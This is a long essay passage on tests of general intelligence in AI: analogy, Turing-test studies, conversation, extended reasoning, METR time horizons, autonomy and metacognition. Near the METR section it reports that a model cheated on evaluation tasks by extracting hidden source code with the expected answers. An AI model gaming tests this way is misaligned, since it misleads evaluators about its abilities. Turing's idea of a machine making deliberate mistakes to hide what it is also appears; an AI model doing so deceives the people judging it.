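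A system's explanations are useful evidence of how it reasons if they match its behaviour. In the ConceptARC study, the models' finished grids followed their stated rules in over 90 percent of the cases researchers examined, so the rules are fairly good evidence of what the models were doing. A tester can make the check stricter by working out what a system's stated rule implies for new cases and seeing whether the system gives those answers. This would catch a system that gives a good explanation but solves the puzzle some other way.

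*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) argues that a model of human thinking must also reproduce people's biases and patterns of error. Like the Newell Test, this requirement is fair for a theory of human thinking but not for an AI. Still, if an AI makes mistakes similar to people's, that is some evidence that it reasons in a similar way.

The hardest thing to test is whether a system draws an analogy without being prompted. Every puzzle above gives the solver both halves of the analogy. Webb and colleagues came closest to removing that help when they gave GPT-3 the doctor's problem. Given only the problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When they also gave it the general's story, it found the intended solution. When they added two irrelevant stories, it went back to the injection until they told it to consider the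 earlier stories. People in the original experiments often needed the same hint.

GPT-3 could then no longer use the analogy once the story left its context window. The clerk's analogy depended on remembering invoices from her old job, so a system with no lasting memory can draw analogies only within a session or from what it learned in training. A system that seems unable to reason by analogy may just lack the memory to do so.

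To test the whole ability, a tester could bury a useful story in a week's worth of other experience and later present a problem that shares its structure but not its subject. An identical copy of the system would get the same week without the story. Then

benefit = share solved with the story − share solved without it

The tester would need newly written pairs of stories and problems, because the general and the doctor are in many psychology textbooks and current models can already give the answer.

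### A minimum for a weak mind

A weak mind can be bad at analogies, so the level of its scores matters less than whether they survive a change of materials. A reasonable minimum would be to

- solve simple analogies in an invented alphabet nearly as often as in a familiar one, even if that isn't very often
- choose the story with the same causes over the story with the same characters, whichever comes first
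- say which parts of two situations correspond and which don't carry over, and answer new cases accordingly
- sometimes use an earlier experience to solve a problem that looks different, without a hint

The system may use tools such as code for counting, as long as it finds the relation itself. For the last item, the experience should be a week old and the test held in a new session, as with memory and learning. If the system solved 30 of 100 problems after the relevant experiences, and its copy solved 10 without them, the benefit of 20 percentage points would be enough, since people miss most of these analogies too.

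## What does the ability to hold a conversation show?

Tests of memory, learning and analogy each examine one capacity, but a conversation might examine all three together. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test based on conversation.

Turing started from a parlour game in which a man and a woman type answers to an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

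Typing hides the machine's body and voice, but Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any human activity. His examples include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet, and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The imaginary witness takes about 30 seconds to add the numbers and is off by 100. Turing later notes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

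Another example shows why conversation seemed to need so many capacities at once. An examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the poet's sonnet. The poet says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The poet replies that the examiner can't be serious, because the phrase means a typical winter's day. To answer this way, the poet needs to know about poetry and Dickens, remember the last few remarks, judge which comparisons work, and guess the examiner's intent.

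Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. This was a separate prediction, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, though people often mistake it for the test's pass mark.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. They first released their results in 2025. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, and the median conversation had eight messages. The interrogator then chose which of the two was human, so random guessing would pick the AI half the time.

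Some of the models were told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others were told only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human, along with background such as recent news.

| System | AI chosen as the human, with persona | AI chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
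| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |

With the persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human much more often than they did the actual human. Without the persona, they identified the human correctly 64 percent of the time, which is better than guessing but would still fulfil Turing's prediction, about 25 years later than he expected. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't all guessing.

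Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instructions and further training could build in the same behaviour. That's fair if the question is whether the model can imitate a person. But GPT-4.5 evidently couldn't work out on its own how to seem human, even when told that this was the goal.

### Longer conversations

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people and a fixed time of 15 minutes. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona, and interrogators chose it as the human in 59 percent of games. The change of model makes it hard to tell whether the extra time helped. LLaMa is a better comparison because it was tested in both versions. Among people recruited online, the share of games in which it was chosen as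 the human fell from 65 to 56 percent, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has much less training text than English and is spoken very differently from how it is written. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for passing as a Finn. Judges read its answers beside a person's, and in 36 games their final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

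The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each, so the conversations weren't really longer. With only 36 verdicts, the study could also have missed a real ability among the judges to be right about two times in three.

### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined interrogators examining a witness on chess and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 percent of conversations included small talk, and only 12 percent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language.

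In Finland, style was a poor guide to whether a writer was human. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 assessments because they assumed a model couldn't write that way, and only two of those assessments were right.

Jones and Bergen say that a machine can't pass the test with simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. The Finnish results suggest that it sometimes can, if judges rely on the wrong cue. Jones and Bergen also point out that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to use slang.

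In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme example of passing without intelligence. His imagined machine stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to send next. Such a machine is impossible in practice. If an interrogator had a million possible things to say at each of four turns, the machine would need 10²⁴ stored conversations, and for the 11 turns of a 15-minute game it would need 10⁶⁶. So a real system that passes must be working out its replies somehow, and longer conversations make stored replies even less plausible.

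Passing a Turing test is good evidence that a system can use language fluently and imitate a stranger in a short chat, but it is almost no evidence of memory across days. Henry Molaison, who talked fluently but couldn't retain new events, would probably have passed a five-minute test. A system can also pass without learning anything from the interrogator, since few people try to teach a stranger something and check whether the stranger has learned it.

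### The parts of a conversation

Suppose the clerk from the invoice office rings a supplier about a price that is slightly too high. She tells him which contract she is reading, because he can't see it. When he mentions "the April one", she asks whether he means the contract or the invoice. She starts speaking soon after he stops. He remarks that his company has always been patient about late payments, and she understands that he would like her to let the extra charge go. She agrees to do so once, and she remembers this when the next invoice is also too high.

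Holding a conversation can involve keeping track of what both speakers know, repairing misunderstandings, taking turns, inferring intentions and keeping commitments. A Turing test can miss a weakness in any of these abilities.

Common ground is psychologists' term for what both speakers know and know that they share. The students in Jones and Bergen's study could ask about campus life, and they identified the human more often than the people recruited online did. They still judged GPT-4.5 with its persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human in 69 percent of games. But the model's instructions included details such as the current psychology courses, so it started with the common ground and didn't need to build it.

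Models seem worse at building common ground as they talk. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared conversations between people with conversations between people and language models. The models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. This may partly be habit, since developers train models to answer rather than to ask.

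The same habit makes misunderstandings hard to repair. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues had a simulated user reveal the requirements of a task one at a time. On average, models scored 39 percent lower than when they got the whole task at once. They did almost as well as with the whole task when the same pieces arrived together in one message, so the drop came from spreading the pieces over several turns. The models tended to guess too early and then stick with the guess. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better.

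Text chat makes turn-taking easy. Jones and Bergen's software let each person send only one message at a time and delayed the AI's replies to make them look natural. In speech, people typically leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns, which is less time than it takes to plan a single word. A listener therefore has to predict when the speaker will finish and start preparing a reply before then.

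Spoken systems have done much worse at passing for human. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that judges took human speakers for human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese, but no system scored above 38 percent in either language. GPT-4o scored 26 percent in English. Poor timing may have given the systems away, but so could an odd voice or stilted wording. GPT-4o without a persona did no better in Jones and Bergen's text games.

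The evidence on inferring intentions is more encouraging, but there is less of it. In a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding hints. It did badly at recognising when a speaker had offended someone by accident, apparently because it avoided giving a definite answer about what the speaker knew. When the researchers asked which explanation was more likely, it usually chose correctly. Newer models may well be better, but Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that social cognition was still one of the areas with large gaps in testing. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators' judgements were among the most accurate when based on how directly witnesses handled questions, so models may still differ from humans in how they respond to people.

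Ordinary Turing tests hardly examine commitments. Finnish judges relied mainly on consistency with earlier answers in only 9 of 178 assessments, and the model's instructions allowed it to forget details and change its mind. A better example comes from 2025, when Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. After an employee questioned the discounts it was giving to nearly all its customers, the model announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days. This is one anecdote about an old model, but it fits the later finding that agents often fail to do tasks they have agreed to do on another day.

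### People who lose language

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language through brain damage. If people needed language to think, severe aphasia would stop them thinking.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases in which people with severe damage to both vocabulary and grammar could still solve mathematical problems, plan, reason logically and about causes, and understand what someone else believed. Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that much reasoning doesn't depend on language. The areas that respond to spoken, written and signed language are largely inactive during arithmetic and many other kinds of reasoning, which use different networks.

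*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the brain's language areas respond when healthy people judge whether a pictured event is plausible. But two people with extensive damage to these areas judged the pictured events almost as well as other people their age, even though they could barely match sentences to pictures. Brain scans alone would have suggested that language was essential to the task.

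Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language mainly serves communication, and point out that languages seem well suited to conveying information efficiently, for example by using short words for common meanings. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies that language isn't for anything, and that it creates thoughts rather than expressing ones that already exist. Whatever language is for, the patients are evidence against the claim that thought requires it. The researchers had checked that the damage affected words and grammar, not just speaking and hearing, which counts against the idea that an inner language survived when speech failed.

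*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports some contrary evidence from a test in which patients sort cards by a rule they have to discover, and the rule then changes. Seventy percent of the patients found at least two of six rules, but nobody with severe trouble understanding words did. Many people who had lost mainly grammar did well, so reasoning may depend more on word meanings than on grammar. But a large injury can damage language and reasoning separately, and a patient who has trouble with words may not understand the task. A clear case of someone reasoning without language is therefore stronger evidence than several cases in which both are impaired.

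The patients had also used language for decades before their injuries. Infants haven't, and in 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds looked longer when a puppet show seemed to give the wrong answer to one plus one. Even scrub jays, which have no language, can apparently remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let the birds hide worms, which rot, and peanuts, which don't. The birds looked for the worms after four hours but for the peanuts after five days.

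Language may still help some capacities to develop. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas described deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up with a new sign language when it had few signs for mental states. These adults were poor at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, and they improved as they learned more of those signs.

### A requirement or a sign?

A complete human-like mind needs the ability to hold a conversation, because people use conversation to teach, make plans and settle disagreements. A system that couldn't do any of this would lack something that nearly every seven-year-old has. Other kinds of mind can exist without it, as crows and babies show. Conversation is also a useful sign of other capacities, but only those the particular conversation requires, and small talk requires very few.

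A more informative test would last a week. On Monday the tester could teach the system a card game and arrange to play on Friday. On Wednesday, in a new session, the tester could change one rule and mention a friend who shares a name with someone they had already discussed. On Friday the system should remember to play, use the new rule, and ask which person the tester means if the name is ambiguous. It wouldn't have to pretend to be human, and it could pass even if it were slow, dull and bad at cards.

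## How long must it be able to keep reasoning?

A system could pass that week-long test without thinking about any one thing for more than a minute, but some problems take an afternoon. Suppose a supplier tells the clerk that her company owes £12,400, but her records show £9,100. She has to explain the £3,300 difference.

She looks for missing invoices first and finds one for £2,600, which leaves £700. Then she spends half an hour checking whether somebody recorded a payment twice, finds nothing wrong, and goes back to the invoices. Eventually she realises that an amount entered with the wrong sign produces an error of twice its size, so she searches for £350 instead and finds an invoice that a colleague had entered as a refund.

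Extended reasoning means taking more time to be more accurate over many steps that depend on one another, which is close to how Herd describes deliberate reasoning in *Real AGI*. The clerk keeps a goal in mind, sets smaller goals along the way, checks whether the figures now agree, and goes back when an idea fails. A pocket calculator can also carry out a long chain of dependent steps, with fewer mistakes, but it doesn't reason in this sense because someone else chose the steps.

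### How a language model keeps going

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it has to answer at once, it has to solve the whole problem within that computation. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each step goes into the context window, and the model can build on it in the next one.

Companies now train models to do this well. They give a model many problems with answers that software can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way had improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on an American mathematics competition for school students. The model's written reasoning grew much longer during training, and it began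 to go back over its earlier steps although nobody had shown it how.

An agent can go further because its harness lets it act, see the result and choose the next step. When the work outgrows the context window, the agent can continue from summaries or notes, but this makes it harder to go back over earlier work. If the clerk had skipped a page when checking the payments and then written only "not the payments" in her notes, she would have no reason to look there again. An agent has the same problem when its summary includes conclusions but not the reasons for them.

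### How errors add up

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single uncaught error ruins the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, it completes 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

Now suppose the system checks each step, and notices and fixes a share *c* of its errors. If *e* is the chance of an error on each step, then

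chance of finishing = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent, the results are as follows.

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A system that catches nine errors in ten can complete ten times as many steps, even though it makes mistakes just as often. But if checking also turned one correct step in a hundred into a wrong one, the system's chance of finishing 100 steps would fall to 33 percent, slightly lower than if it didn't check at all.

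People also depend on catching their errors. In a March analysis, METR (2026), a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, mentions research suggesting that people fail at 0.5 to 1 percent of trivial tasks. Someone who failed that often and never caught a mistake would complete 100 trivial steps correctly only 37 to 61 percent of the time.

The formula treats errors as independent, which they often aren't. If the clerk misreads the date on the supplier's statement, she may make the same mistake in every comparison, and rereading her work won't help if she misreads the date again.

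### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2).

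An agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, and *h* and *β* are the values that best fit the curve to that agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The value of *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

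| Model | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
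| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The first five rows come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the interval for Opus 4.6, which is so wide because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks. Long tasks are also expensive to time. In January, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

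The curve can be misleading. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR had put its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the curve. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. Neither criticism comes close to explaining away the increase from minutes to hours, but both are good reasons to ignore small differences between models.

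### Half the time is not most of the time

METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 has an 80 percent horizon of only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. If uncaught errors were equally likely in every minute of work, the 80 percent horizon would be nearly four hours, or about a third of the 50 percent horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32).

Some of the gap probably comes from noise in the human times. METR's very uncertain correction gives horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six instead of ten. Another likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit a model. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that fails the same task every time is probably missing a skill or some knowledge,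 not simply losing track of what it is doing.

Cheating makes the numbers harder still to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR got three incompatible estimates of the model's 50 percent horizon:

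- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Extended reasoning includes keeping to a goal, and an agent that replaces the tester's goal with an easier one hasn't done that. In some of the failures, the agent may still have reasoned successfully through many dependent steps to find a hidden answer, but it was solving the wrong problem.

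In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

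Written reasoning seems to account for much of this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out intermediate steps and found that its 50 percent horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. That test used different tasks, so the ratio between the two figures wouldn't be meaningful.

### Hours of work and hours of thought

In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50 percent success rate. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can think for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

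Models are fast partly because they have less to look up. Suppose a programmer spends three hours of a four-hour task reading about an unfamiliar programming tool. A model that learned about the tool in training has only the remaining hour of work to do. Its horizon can therefore grow because it knows more, even if it gets no better at following a long argument.

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined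 with better logical reasoning and tool use. That fits the error arithmetic, in which catching mistakes makes a large difference.

But software may be a poor guide to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other tasks, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These low figures don't show that the models reason for less time in these domains, since a blindfolded person would also be slow to make coffee.

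Errors are also unusually easy to catch in software. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, so an agent can learn of a mistake without having to spot it. An agent writing an essay or a business plan has to judge its own work, so *c* in the formula is likely to be lower.

### Work without an answer key

If extended reasoning uses more time to produce more accurate answers, a system capable of it should keep improving as it gets more time. METR has tested something close to this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had been competing since 2024. Each run could spend up to $10,000.

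METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent of improvement. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Agents were often better value than people on small budgets but worse value on larger ones. The human cost is very uncertain, and the volunteers were specialists who had already found the easier improvements. Even so, the result suggests that agents run out of useful things to try sooner than those specialists do. The volunteers METR interviewed said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

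METR's November update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

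Ordinary office work seems to be difficult too. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the institute's standard for employees. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than METR's benchmark does, and that the gap is growing. These data depend on which tasks employees choose to give the agents, so they don't measure ability alone.

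These results are evidence against agents replacing researchers soon. They matter much less to whether a system counts as a weak mind, because most adults couldn't design a useful test of an AI system or speed up the training of a language model either. The philosophical arguments are more relevant, because the models lacked a person's judgement of whether reasoning was good, and a system needs some of that judgement to check its own work.

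### How people manage

People aren't very good at extended reasoning without help. Few adults can multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, because working memory can't hold all the partial results, but many could do it on paper. People also lose track of their reasoning when interrupted, and when they are too tired to think, they sleep and start again from their notes.

People also rely on one another to find mistakes. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before announcing a proof in June 1993. A colleague checking the manuscript asked about a step that turned out to have a serious gap. Wiles needed about another year, and help from his former student Richard Taylor, to repair the proof. Missing the gap did not mean that he lacked extended reasoning.

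Children manage much shorter chains. In 1981 David Klahr and Mitchell Robinson gave children a puzzle that involved moving cans between pegs, and asked them to describe all their moves in advance. More than half of the six-year-olds could plan a perfect solution of six moves. A child who can plan only six moves may still spend an afternoon on a large jigsaw by trying pieces and taking out the ones that don't fit.

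A minimum number of hours would be arbitrary, because the time a system needs for a task depends on how fast it works and how much it already knows. A slow system could take all day over something that a child does in minutes.

### The least that would do

When a weak mind can't solve an unfamiliar problem in one go, it should be able to make progress by working on smaller parts of it while keeping the original goal. It should notice some of its own mistakes, abandon an approach that isn't working, do better when it has more time, and be able to resume after an interruption. It may use notes and tools and ask for facts, but nobody should choose its steps or tell it where it went wrong. Whether it can choose worthwhile goals for itself is a separate question.

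Agents already do much of this in software, where they run a program, read the error message and try something else. A tester should therefore include problems that don't produce error messages, such as planning a journey for several people with conflicting needs or explaining why two sets of accounts disagree. The tester could also plant a mistake in the system's notes during a break and check whether the system finds it when later results stop making sense.

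The error arithmetic also provides a check that even a system that makes many mistakes could pass. Suppose a system gets 90 percent of single steps right. If it never corrected itself, it would solve about 12 percent of problems with 20 dependent steps (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). If it actually solves half of them, and its errors are roughly independent, it must be correcting about two-thirds of its mistakes. That would be enough for a weak mind, even if most adults would solve nearly all the problems.

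## Is the human mind the right standard, and is the list complete?

A system could remember, learn, draw analogies, hold a conversation and reason for hours, yet do nothing until someone gave it a task. It might also be unable to estimate how often it was wrong, and it might never have seen a face. Whether these gaps matter depends on whether the standard is general intelligence or the human mind.

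### Goals of its own

In *Real AGI*, Herd makes autonomy a defining property of AGI, partly because a system that sets its own subgoals can break an unfamiliar task into steps. A reader of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues objected that their ten domains leave out self-direction. The reader argued that we would call it a disability if an adult couldn't start or stop doing things without outside input, and that an AI that waits for a prompt is in the same position.

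Some people are in nearly that position. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage deep in the brain who did almost nothing when alone but became much more active when someone prompted them. Their intellectual abilities were largely intact. They were disabled, but their intelligence wasn't narrow, any more than Henry Molaison's was.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego deny that intelligence requires autonomy. Their February 2026 article in *Nature*, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader, thinks they dismiss autonomy too quickly. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new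 goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly.

Conner is right about subgoals. The clerk who had to explain a £3,300 difference decided to look for missing invoices, then for double payments. A system that needed someone else to make every such decision couldn't solve many unfamiliar problems. But the clerk didn't choose the job, and an oracle that chose all its subgoals but none of its ultimate aims could still be general, though less like a person. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, point out that many researchers now treat motivation as part of intelligence, while in current AI the user or trainer supplies it.

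Systems in 2026 are fairly good at finding subgoals. GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games in its better harness, even though nobody tells the player what counts as winning. There is much less evidence that systems start things unprompted. Chen and colleagues concede that even coding agents typically act only after a user triggers a task. A harness can start an agent on a timer, but that doesn't give the agent a purpose. To test for unprompted action, a tester could put the system in charge of a small office library for a month, with no list of jobs, and count the useful things it did that nobody had requested.

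### Knowing when it is wrong

A mind that couldn't monitor itself would never ask for help, because it wouldn't know it needed any. Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge of one's own abilities, monitoring (such as noticing an error) and control (such as changing strategy after an error).

Herd requires reflection too, but in the comments under his post he doubts that it is a separate ability, since the system is only applying its intelligence to its own thinking. Burnell and colleagues allow that self-knowledge might be a special case of knowledge about the world. This works for general facts about oneself, since a model could learn from a textbook that language models count badly. It works less well for monitoring, because a model can't learn from a textbook that the answer it has just given was a guess.

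Researchers often test monitoring through calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Calibration alone is too easy a test. A system that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and says "60 percent sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The tester could let it withdraw the 40 answers it trusts least. If it chose at random, about 36 of the remaining 60 would be right. If 45 were right, it would have some idea of which answers to trust, which is all a weak mind would need. Young children are also poor at monitoring themselves. In 1970 John Flavell and his colleagues found that many nursery-school children predicted they would remember far more pictures than they could.

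The evidence on metacognition in AI is mixed and mostly old. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions before the last stages of training, but less closely afterwards. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) describes a 2025 experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues still listed metacognition among the areas with large gaps in testing.

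Better indirect evidence that agents can catch their own mistakes is that they now complete software tasks that take people many hours. Errors compound over long tasks, so it is hard to see how agents could finish them without catching many of their own mistakes, although in software, running the program often reveals them.

### Eyes, ears and a body

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean doing what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This history is a reason to be suspicious of the narrower definition, because physical ability was dropped when it proved difficult, not because anyone had shown that minds could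 do without it.

Chen and colleagues argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. But Hawking grew up with ordinary use of his body and learned he was ill at 21. Like Molaison's case, his shows what a mature mind can lose, but it can't establish what a mind needs while it develops. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles from early in life, are a better example. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and his colleagues reported that such children, some of whom had never walked, had intelligence in the normal range.

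Those children could still see, hear, and get other people to do things. Conner suggests that the real reason for requiring a body is that a general intelligence has to act and adapt to what happens next. A system without limbs can get that feedback from a computer game or a software project.

Individual senses are even less essential. Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not need to perceive every modality (sight, sound and so on) to behave intelligently, though each one probably helps. They also treat text as a separate modality, because models take it in directly while people have to see, hear or touch it. In the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, auditory processing is worth 10 percent of the score, so a person deaf from birth could score at most 90 percent. It would be absurd to call that person's mind incomplete. A complete mind needs some way to take in a changing situation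 and affect it, but it doesn't need any particular sense.

Current systems often seem weakest here. They do poorly at making coffee and at solving puzzles from pictures, though newer models may well have better vision.

### Why consciousness isn't on the lists

None of these definitions requires a system to have conscious experience. Burnell and colleagues define faculties by what a system can accomplish, and no agreed task separates a conscious system from one that does the same things without experience. If consciousness were added as a requirement, testers therefore couldn't check whether a system met it.

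The separation between consciousness and intelligence isn't complete. Burnell and colleagues call conscious thought critical for human problem solving. If some task turned out to require consciousness, a test of that task would indirectly test for consciousness. Dietrich and colleagues leave open how the two are related, and they reject claims, made without waiting for evidence, that AIs must be conscious or can't be. They still think the possibility of conscious AI matters morally, which is a good reason to investigate it separately from intelligence.

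### The claim that general intelligence is already here

Chen and colleagues ask for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within them. They don't ask for perfection, for mastery of every task, for a humanlike design, or for more than human ability. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they then weigh evidence in three tiers:

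- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make

They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can tell without one that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

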